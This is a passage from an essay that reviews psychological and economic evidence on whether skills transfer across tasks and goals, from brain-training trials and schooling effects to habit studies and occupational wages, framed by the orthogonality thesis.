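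Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 comparisons of this kind, which raised the overall effect to .21. When they also removed results with no test before the lessons, and a few outliers, the effect was .23, with a confidence interval from .14 to .33. In the 21 removed comparisons, the music pupils did .13 worse than the children who had trained in the tested skill, but this difference was not significant, and they suggest that far transfer from music may rival near transfer from language training.

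Their criticism of the control groups is right, and it also affects the second-order meta-analysis, which included many of the same studies. But the .23 combines active and passive control groups, so it may still include some of the benefit of doing any new activity. Bigand and Tillmann report that the type of control group made no significant difference in their data, which is weaker than showing it made no difference. The comparison between music and language training is also imprecise, with only eight studies and a confidence interval from −.35 to .10. Music training may well have a small effect on some school skills, but there is little reason to think it raises broad ability.

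### Speed training and dementia

Studies that test people right after a course might miss benefits that take years to appear. The best evidence on this comes from ACTIVE, a randomised trial that enrolled 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. Participants had up to ten sessions of training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or no training. The speed group practised finding visual information on a screen as the displays became more complex and appeared for shorter times. Some people in each training group also got booster sessions 11 and 35 months later.

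According to UF Health's *Decades later brain training lowers dementia risk*, after five years trained participants reported less difficulty with tasks such as cooking and managing money. After ten years, the reasoning and speed groups were still better at the skills they had trained. The reports of easier daily life are more relevant to far transfer, but participants knew whether they had been trained, and the control group had no alternative activity.

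Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, used medical insurance claims up to 2019 rather than self-reports to track dementia diagnoses in 2,021 participants. None of the three training groups as a whole had a significantly lower risk of dementia than the control group. But among people who had speed training and at least one booster session, the rate of diagnosis was 25% lower than among controls (confidence interval 5% to 41%). MedLink reports that 105 of the 264 people in this boosted group (40%) were diagnosed, compared with 239 of 491 controls (49%). Speed training without boosters made no difference.

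This comparison favours the boosted group, because only people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions could get boosters. People who attend that reliably may be healthier or more organised, and the control group was not selected for attendance. A fairer comparison includes only people who qualified for boosters and were randomly assigned to get them or not. In that comparison, the rate of diagnosis was 19% lower with boosters, but the confidence interval extends to no difference. Coe and colleagues acknowledge that they mistakenly left the booster analysis out of their registered plan, though boosters had been part of the trial from the start.

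With three kinds of training, each with and without boosters, one positive result could be due to chance. An earlier follow-up, which defined dementia differently, also found a lower risk in the speed group after ten years. This makes chance somewhat less likely, although both results come from the same people. If the effect is real, it matters for public health and would count as a broad benefit, since dementia damages many abilities at once. But protecting people from a disease is different from making them generally more able. It's also hard to attribute the result to mental exercise in general, because training in reasoning and memory did not have the same effect.

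### Reading lessons and mathematics tests

A recent school trial offers better evidence of transfer between subjects. In *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, Gilbert and Kim (2026) analysed a reading programme that builds vocabulary and knowledge through science and social studies. Researchers randomly assigned thirty schools in a city in the southeastern United States to teach the programme either in all of the first three grades or only in third grade. Fourteen months after the programme ended, children who had done all three years scored .14 higher in mathematics than the other group, although the programme taught no mathematics. They had started slightly behind, so the real effect may be larger.

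Gilbert and Kim estimate that better reading accounts for about half of the gain. This seems plausible because most of the state test consisted of word problems, and the questions the state has released include no plain arithmetic. In one question, a cafeteria manager ordered 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, 879 more than on Thursday, and the child must work out how many he ordered on Thursday. A child who misreads "879 more than on Thursday" may add the numbers instead of subtracting. Gilbert and Kim also cite an experiment by Fuchs and colleagues in which lessons in reading comprehension improved children's solutions to word problems by about half a standard deviation.

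Gilbert and Kim acknowledge that whether this is far transfer depends on the definition. Reading and mathematics are different subjects, but both tests involve understanding a paragraph, which Thorndike would have called an identical element. The researchers had no results for individual questions, so they couldn't check whether the children had also got better at calculation. The other half of the gain remains unexplained, as they found no sign that it came from greater enjoyment of reading or better social and emotional skills. The estimate of reading's contribution is also less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers assigned the programme at random but not how well each child read afterwards.

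The trial shows that a skill can be useful for many tasks without being a general ability. A person who reads well can use that skill to follow a contract, a recipe or a chess book, whatever their goal.

### Schooling and IQ

School is the longest course of mental training that most people take, and it seems to raise IQ. This is hard to show because children who do well on mental tests also tend to stay in school longer. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) therefore pooled only studies that could separate the effect of schooling from this tendency. Across 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, they found gains of roughly one to five IQ points for each extra year of education.

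The estimated gain depended on the study method. Studies that adjusted for an intelligence test taken earlier in life found about one point per year of school. Studies of legal changes that made whole age groups stay in school longer found about two. The largest estimates, about five points, came from comparing children born just before and just after the cutoff for starting school, who are almost the same age but differ by a year of school. The benefits were still present in older people and appeared in every broad kind of mental ability that the studies measured.

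These gains are consistent with the failure of brain training. A school year includes roughly 1,000 hours of lessons, so even a gain of five points a year is only one point per 200 hours. The first ten sessions of the ACTIVE trial took about 12 hours. At the same rate, they would add .06 of a point, too little for any brain-training trial to detect. Sala and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that if years of school have only a modest effect on general ability, a few weeks of games are unlikely to do more. But the same comparison implies that the failed trials, though good evidence that brain training is not a quick way to raise general ability, are weak evidence about the effects of thousands of hours of varied learning.

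An IQ score adds up results on several tests, so it can rise without a rise in *g* if a person improves at only a few of them. If schooling raised *g*, it should improve each test score in proportion to that test's loading on *g*. For example, a rise of half a standard deviation in *g* would add .40 standard deviations to scores on a test with a loading of .8 and .20 to scores on a test with a loading of .4. A gain in vocabulary with no change in reaction time would not fit this pattern.

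Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) tested this in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* They studied 1,091 people in Scotland who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a battery of tests at about 70. People with more education did better at 70 than their scores at 11 predicted. The model that best fitted the data linked education directly to particular tests, with no effect on *g*. The study covers only one group, born in 1936, and education was not randomly assigned, but it suggests that the later finding of higher IQ could come from improvements in many specific skills.

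Which of these is right may not matter much for the question about goals. If *g* only summarises many processes, as in mutualism and process overlap theory, schools never had a single ability to raise. A person with a larger vocabulary, better arithmetic and more practice at reasoning from diagrams is also better equipped to pursue almost any goal. Schooling is strong evidence that learning can have broad effects, but weaker evidence that people have one trainable ability behind everything they do.

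### Graduate training and everyday reasoning

What students learn also matters. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett (1988) tested American graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the start of their training and again two years later. Some problems required statistical reasoning or spotting flaws in evidence, and many of these were about everyday events. For instance, someone who has learned about small samples should be less surprised when a batter has two spectacular weeks and then an ordinary season. Other problems tested conditional logic, such as working out which cases could break a rule of the form "if A, then B".

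Psychology and medical students got better at the problems about statistics and evidence, and psychology students improved most. Both groups and the law students also improved at conditional logic. The chemistry students improved at none of these, although their courses were presumably no less demanding. If hard study strengthened the mind in general, as defenders of Latin once claimed, chemistry should have helped too.

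The students had chosen their subjects, so the psychology students may have been more interested in everyday reasoning and more ready to learn it. But the pattern closely matches what each subject teaches. Psychologists and doctors reason about people who vary and about causes that are hard to isolate, while chemists can usually control their materials. The study therefore supports a limited version of the old doctrine, in which people can use a rule far beyond the classroom if it applies widely and they learn it well.

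This fits Barnett and Ceci's point that transfer depends on whether someone has learned a fixed procedure or a general principle. It also helps explain why brain training does so badly at raising broad ability. A person who practises remembering the position of squares on a screen learns very little that applies to anything else.

### General skills that people already have

In *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Why Teaching Generic Skills Does Not Work* (2014), André Tricot and John Sweller offer a different explanation for the failures. They build on the psychologist David Geary's distinction between biologically primary and biologically secondary knowledge. Humans evolved to pick up primary knowledge, such as how to speak their first language or recognise faces, without lessons. Secondary knowledge, such as reading and algebra, is too recent for humans to have evolved a special ability to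 learn it, and most people need to be taught it.

Tricot and Sweller argue that general problem-solving skills are primary, meaning they are so important that people acquire them automatically. One example is means-ends analysis, in which a person compares the present situation with the one they want and looks for a step that reduces the difference. On this account, a course in these skills adds nothing, and experts differ from novices mainly in their knowledge of the subject, such as the chess master's store of familiar patterns.

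If they are right, failed training is not evidence that general competence is absent. Their theory supports the earlier objection that a general capacity might exist but hardly respond to training, because people already had the general skills before the course began.

However, someone who thinks there are no general skills would also expect the courses to fail, so we can't tell from the trials which explanation is correct. Tricot and Sweller need separate evidence that people have these skills, and there is some. Beginners often use means-ends analysis on puzzles that nobody has taught them to solve. The graduate students are harder to explain, because they learned something from their courses that they could use in everyday life. Tricot and Sweller could reasonably say that statistics is a subject like any other and that these students had learned more of it, but a "domain" that includes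 medical trials, baseball and gossip about the neighbours is broad. Their theory also doesn't explain why some people do so much better than others on tests of reasoning. If everyone has the same basic strategies, people must differ in something else, such as how much they can keep in mind while using them.

Means-ends analysis is a useful example for the argument about goals because a person needs a goal to compare with the present situation before starting. The method works the same way whatever the goal is, though the person still needs to know enough about the subject to find the right steps.

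## What happens when the goal changes and the task stays the same

When a chess master tries to lose, only the goal changes. A master who works out moves from an understanding of the game should be able to use that understanding for either goal, but one who mostly repeats moves that have led to wins should find much of that skill useless. Researchers have tested both possibilities, though mostly with mazes, key presses and simple choice games.

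### Planning and stored habits

According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, a planner can take on a new goal more easily than a cached policy, which is a stored habit of action fitted to one goal. For example, suppose a farmer has learned that an orchard earns 12 a day because it yields 3 baskets of apples that sell for 4 each. If the price changes, a farmer who remembers only the 12 can't work out the new earnings, because 2 baskets at 6 would also have earned 12. A farmer who remembers the 3 baskets can multiply by the new price.

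Planning is slow, however. If each chess position allows about 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. A cached policy goes straight from the position to a move. To be ready for any goal, a planner also has to keep information that its current goal doesn't need. Millidge points out that a system trained only to do well on one measure learns what matters for that measure and can't recover the rest later. For example, a farmer who never noticed how much firewood the orchard yields can't say what the orchard is worth to someone who needs fuel.

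For these reasons, Millidge doesn't expect abilities and goals to be completely separate in people or machines. His *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* argues that people use both stored responses and planning. They rely almost entirely on stored responses when a task is familiar, they aren't concentrating or they have too much to think about, and they can plan when a problem is new and they have the energy. The Go program AlphaGo also combined the two, using stored judgements to guide its search through possible moves.

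These inefficiencies come from switching between goals rather than from having any particular goal. A system specialised in making paperclips could be as efficient as one specialised in winning at chess, so Millidge's argument is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's thought experiment about people than to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

Jessica Taylor, who rejects the strong form, also doubts that human brains have separate parts for beliefs and values. She argues that whatever assigns value may already contain lessons from experience, as the farmer's 12 does, and that language and reflection change what people care about as their knowledge grows. If she is right, nobody could replace one goal in a brain with another without disturbing much else. But her argument concerns what people value for its own sake, and she supports it with general observations, not experiments. Even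 if she is right, a person could still be good at pursuing an aim that a researcher sets for an afternoon.

### Learning a maze before there is food in it

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a test in which rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food for the first ten days and did about as badly as the second, but found food from the eleventh day on. By the next day, these rats were making about as few errors as the first group.

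Psychologists call this latent learning. If the rats had learned only by repeating turns that led to food, the third group should have needed many rewarded runs to catch up. It needed only one, so the rats had apparently learned the layout while wandering during the ten unrewarded days and could use it once they had a reason to.

The experiment shows that an animal can acquire knowledge before it has the goal the knowledge later serves. But the rats may already have had some goal at first. The experimenters took them out of the maze when they reached the end, which a rat may well find rewarding, and this could explain why even the second group improved slightly. The third group also gained a goal without having to give up an opposing one. A rat that had spent months running to one corner for food might find it harder to start avoiding that corner.

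Latent learning doesn't prove that rats plan, because there is a cheaper way to get the same result. An animal could store predictions about where it will end up from each place, without storing how good those places are. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning in this way. The name for such a store of predictions is a successor representation. According to *Reward Bases*, the value of being in place *x* is then

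V(x) = Σᵧ M(y,x) × r(y),

where M(y,x) is how often the animal expects to visit place *y* after *x*, with later visits counting for less, and r(y) is the reward at *y*.

Suppose someone leaving a station expects to pass a bakery on 80% of walks and a bookshop on 20%. Ignoring any discount for later visits, the value of setting out is 0.8 times the value of the bakery plus 0.2 times the value of the bookshop. If a diet makes the bakery worthless, they can recalculate that value at once. But if the road to the bakery closes, the stored 80% will be wrong until they relearn it or think through the route. A person relying on stored predictions therefore adapts more easily to a change in what they want than to a change in how the world works.

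### Changed rewards and changed routes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people show this difference. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game, they watched three-step sequences and learned which of two starting points led to more money. The experimenters then changed something and showed only the later steps, so nobody saw what now followed from the starting points. In some games, the two end points swapped rewards. In others, the rewards stayed in place, but the middle steps now led to the opposite ends. Both changes made the other starting point better by the same amount. Finally, people said which starting point they preferred.

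The theories predict different results. Someone who had stored only the value of each starting point would not adjust to either the new rewards or the new routes. Someone with only stored predictions would adjust to the new rewards but not to the new routes. A full planner who had noticed the changes would adjust equally well to either.

People adjusted to both the new rewards and the changed routes, but significantly more to the new rewards. They also took longer to answer when the routes had changed. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions with some planning, which would explain why they adjusted only partly to changed routes and took longer to answer. In a second experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle and again adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes.

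This result is encouraging on the question of competence and goals, because new rewards come close to a change of goal and new routes come close to a change of task. If people's knowledge were tied more tightly to what they want than to how things work, new rewards should have caused more trouble than new routes. However, people learned these sequences in minutes and had no old skill to lose. They also wanted money throughout, and the new rewards changed only which place was worth reaching to get it.

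Another weakness of stored predictions is that they depend on past goals. The walker's 80% reflects the turns they usually take, which suited what they used to want. If their goal is entirely new, they may need a route they have never walked.

### Old solutions for new goals

AI researchers have developed a precise version of this idea. A learner keeps a few solutions that worked for earlier goals and remembers the features each one produces, meaning the amounts of various things that someone might or might not want. A goal is a list of weights, one for each feature. The value of an option is the sum of its expected features multiplied by the goal's weights:

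value = feature 1 × weight 1 + feature 2 × weight 2 + …

Suppose a person knows two walks. Walk A passes 3 cafés and 1 bookshop (3,1), and walk B passes 1 café and 4 bookshops (1,4). A river path passes neither (0,0), but the person has never taken it.

| Goal | Weights | Walk A | Walk B | River path (never learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Find cafés** | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Find bookshops** | (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
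| **Find either** | (1, 1) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| **Avoid both** | (−1, −1) | −4 | −5 | 0 |

For the first three goals, the person can pick the best walk immediately, even if they have never looked for both kinds of shop before. When they want to avoid shops, the formula still gives the right value for each walk they know and correctly ranks A above B. But both walks are bad, and the person isn't considering the good option.

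*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a learner who reuses old solutions in this way does at least as well as with any single one of them. When a goal takes many steps, the learner can do better than all of them by switching between them along the way. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same method and states its main assumption, that all the problems share the same world and features and differ only in their rewards. The guarantee only compares the learner with its old solutions, however, and *State2vec* (2019) points out that the result will be far from the best possible if the new problem differs a lot from all the old ones. In the table, −4 satisfies the guarantee even though the river path scores 0.

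In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) tested whether people reuse solutions like this. Participants played a game in which they made two choices in a row and the rewards kept changing. Across three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, those who learned the game behaved as if they were applying old solutions to new rewards. This result doesn't cover people who never learned the game, who may have used some other method.

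In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) used a game that could distinguish reusing a strategy from full planning. In a brain scanner, 38 people chose between four cities that held different numbers of three kinds of gem. Before each choice they saw the price of each kind, which could be negative. One city held 120, 50 and 110 gems, so at prices of 2, −1 and −1 it paid 240 − 50 − 110 = 80. During training, the best choice was always one of the same two cities. The experimenters then introduced four new sets of prices at which one of the other two cities paid most, and stopped telling people how much they had earned.

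People kept choosing the two familiar cities in 69% of these test trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they did, they picked the better of the two 93% of the time. Which one was better depended on prices they had never seen before, so they were clearly not just pressing the same button as before. This is strong evidence that people can quickly apply what they know to new goals, at least when the goals are as simple as a list of prices.

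The preference for familiar cities looks like a failure of flexibility, but the payoffs make it less worrying:

| New prices | Better familiar city | Best city overall |
|---|---|---|
| **2, −1, −1** | 80 | 90 |
| **−1, 1, 1** | 160 | 180 |
| **1, −1, 1** | 180 | 200 |
| **1, 1, −1** | 240 | 250 |

Someone who always reused the better familiar city would earn 165 per choice on average, compared with 180 for a perfect planner and 77 for someone who chose at random. The participants earned 147. Reusing old solutions would earn only 15 less than perfect planning, so it may have been a sensible way to save effort. The experiment never gave people a goal for which every familiar option was bad, such as avoiding all shops, so it doesn't show whether they would have looked elsewhere if it had.

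People may also have avoided the other cities because they barely knew them, having visited each in only about 6% of training trials. In a memory test after the last round, people who made larger errors about the gems in these cities also tended to reuse old solutions more. So the limit may be in what people had learned while pursuing the old goals, as Millidge's argument suggests, rather than in how they used that knowledge.

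The reuse theory doesn't explain all the results either. Only half of the participants fully followed its predictions. With the new prices that were least like any seen in training, choices were evenly split between the familiar city and the best one. Hall-McMaster and colleagues suggest that some people may have judged new prices by their similarity to old ones. The brain scans showed signs of the better familiar choice in visual and prefrontal areas, and people with stronger signals in the visual areas reused it more often. But the researchers found no sign of the gem numbers, which anyone using the formula would need. The scans therefore give more support to the claim that people recall old solutions than to the claim that they evaluate them with this formula.

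A chess master who decides to lose knows a great many methods, nearly all of them learned for winning. Some will be useful, such as ways of forcing the opponent to move a particular piece. But the master may not have in memory a reliable method for making an unwilling opponent give checkmate. The master could find one by planning, using far more knowledge than a novice has.

### Habits after the reward has lost its value

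Cached policies should be easiest to see when an animal keeps doing something whose result it no longer wants. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard test, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating the pellets. The rat then returns to the lever but gets no food, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing leads to.

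After moderate training, rats press a lever less when they no longer want the food it delivers, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the food. After extensive training they tend to keep pressing, so the sight of the lever seems to have become enough to prompt the action. An action that first served a goal can apparently become a habit. If human skills changed in this way, experts would be less able than beginners to use their skills for a new goal.

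In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same change in people. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing as before. The experiment had only 31 participants, and other researchers have struggled to replicate the result.

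De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through long practice and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to one wrist or the other. Some practised each response twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students it would receive no more shocks. Students who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. Two of the other attempts used Tricomi's own task.

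Two later teams, one led by Eva Pool and the other by Rani Gera, also found that three days of training had no more effect than one. But most people kept pressing for the unwanted snack after either amount of training, and the teams concluded that a single day is enough to form a habit. If so, human skill might be tied to its original goal almost from the start.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, give a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack because they knew they could save it for later. In Gera's data, people whose liking for the snack had fallen less were more likely to keep pressing. To avoid this problem, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues trained 107 students with money and then made one of the rewards stand for a loss. Most students adjusted, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who didn't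 were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

This explanation is more convincing because it accounts for differences between people that the theory of fast habits does not explain. It also shows how easily a researcher can mistake an unchanged goal for an inflexible skill, since someone may keep pressing because they want a snack for the journey home, not out of habit.

Other tests have given similar results. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, reversed the effect of a response so that making it prevented the reward, and they also detected no habits. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made responses feel more automatic but did not make people more likely to persist with them after the outcomes changed in value.

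Habits do appear when people have to hurry. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave the old, practised response if they had to answer very quickly, but the correct new one if they had a little longer to prepare. People therefore seem to keep old habits and override them when they have time. A chess master who is trying to lose might do well in a slow game but capture an undefended queen with only seconds left.

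These experiments are limited in two ways. Three days of pressing keys is very little practice compared with a career, and habits strong enough to measure may take weeks or months of repetition to build. The tests also mostly ask people to stop doing something. Pressing a key less often takes no skill, so doing it shows that the old goal no longer controls the action, but not that the practice helps with a new goal.

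### Reading code and writing it

Studies of practised skill come closer to the second point. In their 1989 book, Singley and Anderson devote a chapter to use specificity, the claim that practising knowledge for one use helps only with that use. The claim follows from the theory of production rules, the if-then instructions they used to explain transfer between text editors. In the programming language LISP, for example, the instruction *car* returns the first item of a list. Reading code requires a rule such as "if I want to know what *car* gives, take the first item of the list". Writing code requires another, such as "if I want the first item of a list, write *car*". The two rules depend on the same fact, but their conditions and actions differ, so practice with one should not strengthen the other.

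According to the theory, beginners in either activity work from the fact itself, which they can use both ways. With practice, they come to rely on rules specific to the use they practice. Transfer between the uses should therefore be high at first and account for less and less of a person's ability as they gain experience. The LISP learners who became much better at reading code than at writing it seem to support this.

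This may be the best evidence that competence is tied to goals, because the material stays the same and only its use changes. But Nancy Pennington, Robert Nicolich and Irene Rahm challenged it in 1995. They also trained people to work out what LISP code does or to write it, and found considerably more transfer than would be expected from the few rules the two tasks share. They attributed this to factual understanding, which people keep developing as they practise and can apply to either task.

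The two results are compatible, since people can be best at what they have practised and still gain a good deal at something else. The second finding matters more for the question about goals, because a learner who gets better at writing code by practising reading it has a skill that is partly separable from its first use, even if practising writing would have helped more.

Reading and writing code also differ in more than their goals. A reader follows instructions to their result, while a writer starts with a desired result and searches for instructions that would produce it. Playing to win and playing to lose are more alike, because in both cases the player imagines a move, works out the likely replies and compares the results. A better comparison would be two programmers who both write code, one to make a program run and the other to make it fail unnoticed. Many of the first programmer's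 rules might well serve the second, since both have to understand what the program does.

### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

Even when knowledge could serve a new goal, a familiar solution may come to mind first and stop people from finding a better one. The best-known demonstration is the water-jar experiment Abraham Luchins published in 1942. In a typical practice problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the person has to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. The same method works when the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 and the person needs 20, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much quicker to fill the first jar and pour off 3. After practice, people stuck to the roundabout method even on problems like this one.

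Luchins also included a problem that the old method can't solve. The person has jars of 28, 76 and 3 and needs 25. The old method gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives the right amount. Many people who had practised the roundabout method failed to find this solution, although it is easy for anyone without that practice. So practising a method can do harm even after the method has obviously stopped working.

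Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found a similar effect in skilled chess players in 2008. They showed the players positions with two winning solutions, a well-known one that took five moves and a less familiar one that took three, and asked for the shortest. Many strong players found the familiar solution and missed the quicker one. When the experimenters changed the position slightly so the familiar solution no longer worked, players of the same strength found the three-move win. The familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker.

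The researchers also tracked where some of the players were looking. After finding the first solution, the players said, and evidently believed, that they were searching for a better one. But their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. An old idea can apparently influence what people notice without their knowing it, which makes the influence hard to correct just by deciding to think differently.

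This is a serious difficulty for a master who wants to lose. Years of practice have made winning moves easy to see, so the master may overlook moves that would force the opponent to win. However, the players in these experiments had found a solution that achieved their goal and had little reason to give it up, whereas someone playing to lose would know at once that a quick checkmate was wrong. Luchins's last problem suggests that knowing an answer is wrong isn't always enough, but his participants had learned a single trick a few minutes earlier and understood little else about the jars.

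Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found that the effect was weaker in stronger players, and that the very best often looked beyond the familiar solution. If long practice simply replaced understanding with fixed habits, we would expect the opposite. The strongest players have the most practised patterns, but they also know more alternatives and can calculate further ahead, which helps them when their first idea is wrong. If the same is true when the goal changes, the players with the most practice at winning may also be the quickest to learn to play for a loss.

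## What people keep when their aims or occupations change

The experiments on people whose goals changed lasted hours or days, and the participants pursued whatever aim a researcher gave them. Outside the laboratory, people pursue their own aims for decades. If ability were tied to particular aims, more able and less able people would want noticeably different things. And if skills were useful only for their original purpose, people who change occupation would have to start as beginners. Most of the evidence on these two points comes from questionnaires and wage records.

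### Ability and personality

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: openness (curiosity about ideas and art), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness (roughly, warmth and concern for others) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). These traits affect what people care about, though none of them is a goal. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, pooled data from 162,636 people. Openness correlated most strongly with intelligence, at .20, followed by neuroticism, at −.09. Anglim and colleagues also quote an earlier meta-analysis by Judge and colleagues, which found correlations with intelligence of .02 for extraversion, −.04 for conscientiousness and .00 for agreeableness.

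At a correlation of .20, someone of above-average intelligence has a 56% chance of being above average in openness. Even this may partly reflect the questionnaires used to measure openness, which include questions about whether people enjoy thinking about difficult ideas, and people tend to like what they are good at. Agreeableness matters more for the argument about goals because it comes closest to measuring whether a person wants others to do well. In Judge's figures, intelligence does not predict agreeableness.

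General ability can correlate more strongly with one part of a personality trait than with the trait as a whole. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) report a correlation of −.08 between general ability and neuroticism, based on about 403,000 people, and a correlation of −.18 with depression, which is one part of neuroticism. In *Cross-Cutting Trends in Our Results*, a chapter based on more than 3,500 meta-analyses, they conclude that personality and cognitive ability "are not independent domains". Many of the correlations are indeed not zero, but −.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variance. Depression is also a matter of mood more than of aims, and it may lower people's test scores.

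### Ability and interests

Vocational interests are closer to aims than personality traits are, because they concern what people want to do. The psychologist John Holland divided them into six types. Pässler, Beinicke and Hell (2015), in *Interests and intelligence*, pooled 27 studies of interests and mental abilities, covering 55,297 people, and estimated how each type correlates with *g* after correcting for measurement error.

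| Type of interest | What the person likes | Correlation with *g* |
|---|---|---|
| **Investigative** | Science | .28 |
| **Realistic** | Tools, machines, outdoor work | .23 |
| **Conventional** | Orderly work with data | .01 |
| **Artistic** | Writing, visual and performing arts | −.03 |
| **Enterprising** | Leading and persuading | −.08 |
| **Social** | Working with people | −.19 |

Pässler and colleagues repeat an old comparison by the psychologist Edward Strong, in which ability is the motor of a boat and interests are the rudder. This is close to investment theory, in which interests guide what people choose to learn. The table suggests that ability and interests are not quite separate. Narrower abilities show a similar pattern. Realistic interests correlate at .34 with spatial ability, and artistic interests correlate at .22 with verbal ability but −.18 with numerical ability. One reason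 may be that children who find science easy come to enjoy it. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who likes engines will learn more about them.

These links seem to depend on time and place. Among men, the correlation between realistic interests and *g* was negative in older generations and positive in younger ones. This result is tentative because there were only a few samples from each generation. If it holds up, schools and job markets are a more likely cause of these links than any necessary connection between intelligence and wanting to work with machines.

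Holland's types also mostly describe the tasks people like rather than what they hope to achieve by doing them. Of two chemists with equally strong investigative interests, one might want to cure a disease and the other to make a poison. A correlation of .28 between *g* and an interest in science therefore doesn't show whether intelligent people have different goals from other people.

### Ability and crime

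Antisocial behaviour is better evidence about people's goals, because some people who harm others want to do so. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019) found that intelligence correlated at −.13 with both antisocial personality disorder, a lasting disregard for the rights of others, and conduct disorder, a comparable pattern in children. The correlation with oppositional defiant disorder, in which children persistently defy adults, was slightly positive, at .06. The results varied considerably between studies.

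Long-term studies of offending also find that intelligence offers some protection, especially to people otherwise at high risk. Ttofi, a Cambridge criminologist, and her co-authors report an odds ratio of 2.32 in high-risk groups (confidence interval 1.49 to 3.63), compared with 1.33 in low-risk groups (0.88 to 2.01). If half of the less intelligent people in a high-risk group did not offend, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean that about 70% of the more intelligent people did not offend.

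This need not mean that intelligent people have kinder goals. Someone who wants money and is good at school has more legal ways to get it. A thief and a banker may want the same things and differ mainly in their opportunities. Self-control may also explain part of the difference. According to PsyPost's *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores*, the link extends to impulsive violence, and a person who hits someone in a temper may regret it a minute later.

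### Why weak correlations cannot settle the matter

A weak correlation between intelligence and goals is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which allows some combinations to be more common than others. Suppose antisocial tendencies and intelligence both follow a bell curve and correlate at −.13, and that 5% of people have tendencies strong enough to count as a disorder. Among people with an IQ of 130, about 2.7% would still meet that threshold. This is better evidence for the thesis than Armstrong's hand-picked scientists.

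But this evidence can't prove the thesis, because people share most of their basic drives. Nearly everyone wants food, safety, company and the respect of others, and most parents care about their children. The problem resembles range restriction in hiring, because psychologists have compared people whose final goals vary only a little relative to all the goals a mind might have. If great intelligence ruled out a goal that nobody in these studies had, such as wanting paperclips for their own sake, the correlations would look the same.

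A strong correlation would not refute the thesis either. If every highly intelligent person were kind, the cause might be something in human genes or upbringing that affects both traits, and a mind with a different origin might lack it. The observed correlations are evidence against a more modest objection, that intelligence visibly leads people towards one set of values. Among people who already have broadly human goals, intelligence seems to have this effect only slightly, if at all.

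### What a new occupation costs

Economists call the knowledge and skills that make people productive at work human capital. They can't observe it directly, so they usually infer it from wages. In the simplest approach, they compare workers with the same schooling and total years of work, and estimate how much more people earn for each year in their current occupation. Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii (2009) estimated from American data that five years in an occupation raise wages by 12% to 20%. They and others also found that years with the same employer make little difference to wages once researchers account for years in the same occupation or industry. Workers therefore seem to learn skills useful to other employers in the same line of work, but less useful outside it.

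However, an occupation is only a label for a collection of tasks, and different occupations can share many of them. If people become more productive at repairing, calculating or negotiating, they should be able to take that skill to any job that requires it. Economists call this task-specific human capital. To estimate how much of it a worker can take along, they first need to know how similar two occupations are. One common measure describes each occupation by how much of each task it involves and calculates

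similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the amounts of task *i* in the two occupations. The result is 1 if the mix of tasks is identical and 0 if the occupations have no tasks in common. In this invented example, the numbers are shares of working time.

| | Analysis | Dealing with people | Manual work | Similarity to mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanic** | .2 | .1 | .7 | 1.00 |
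| **Electrician** | .3 | .1 | .6 | .98 |
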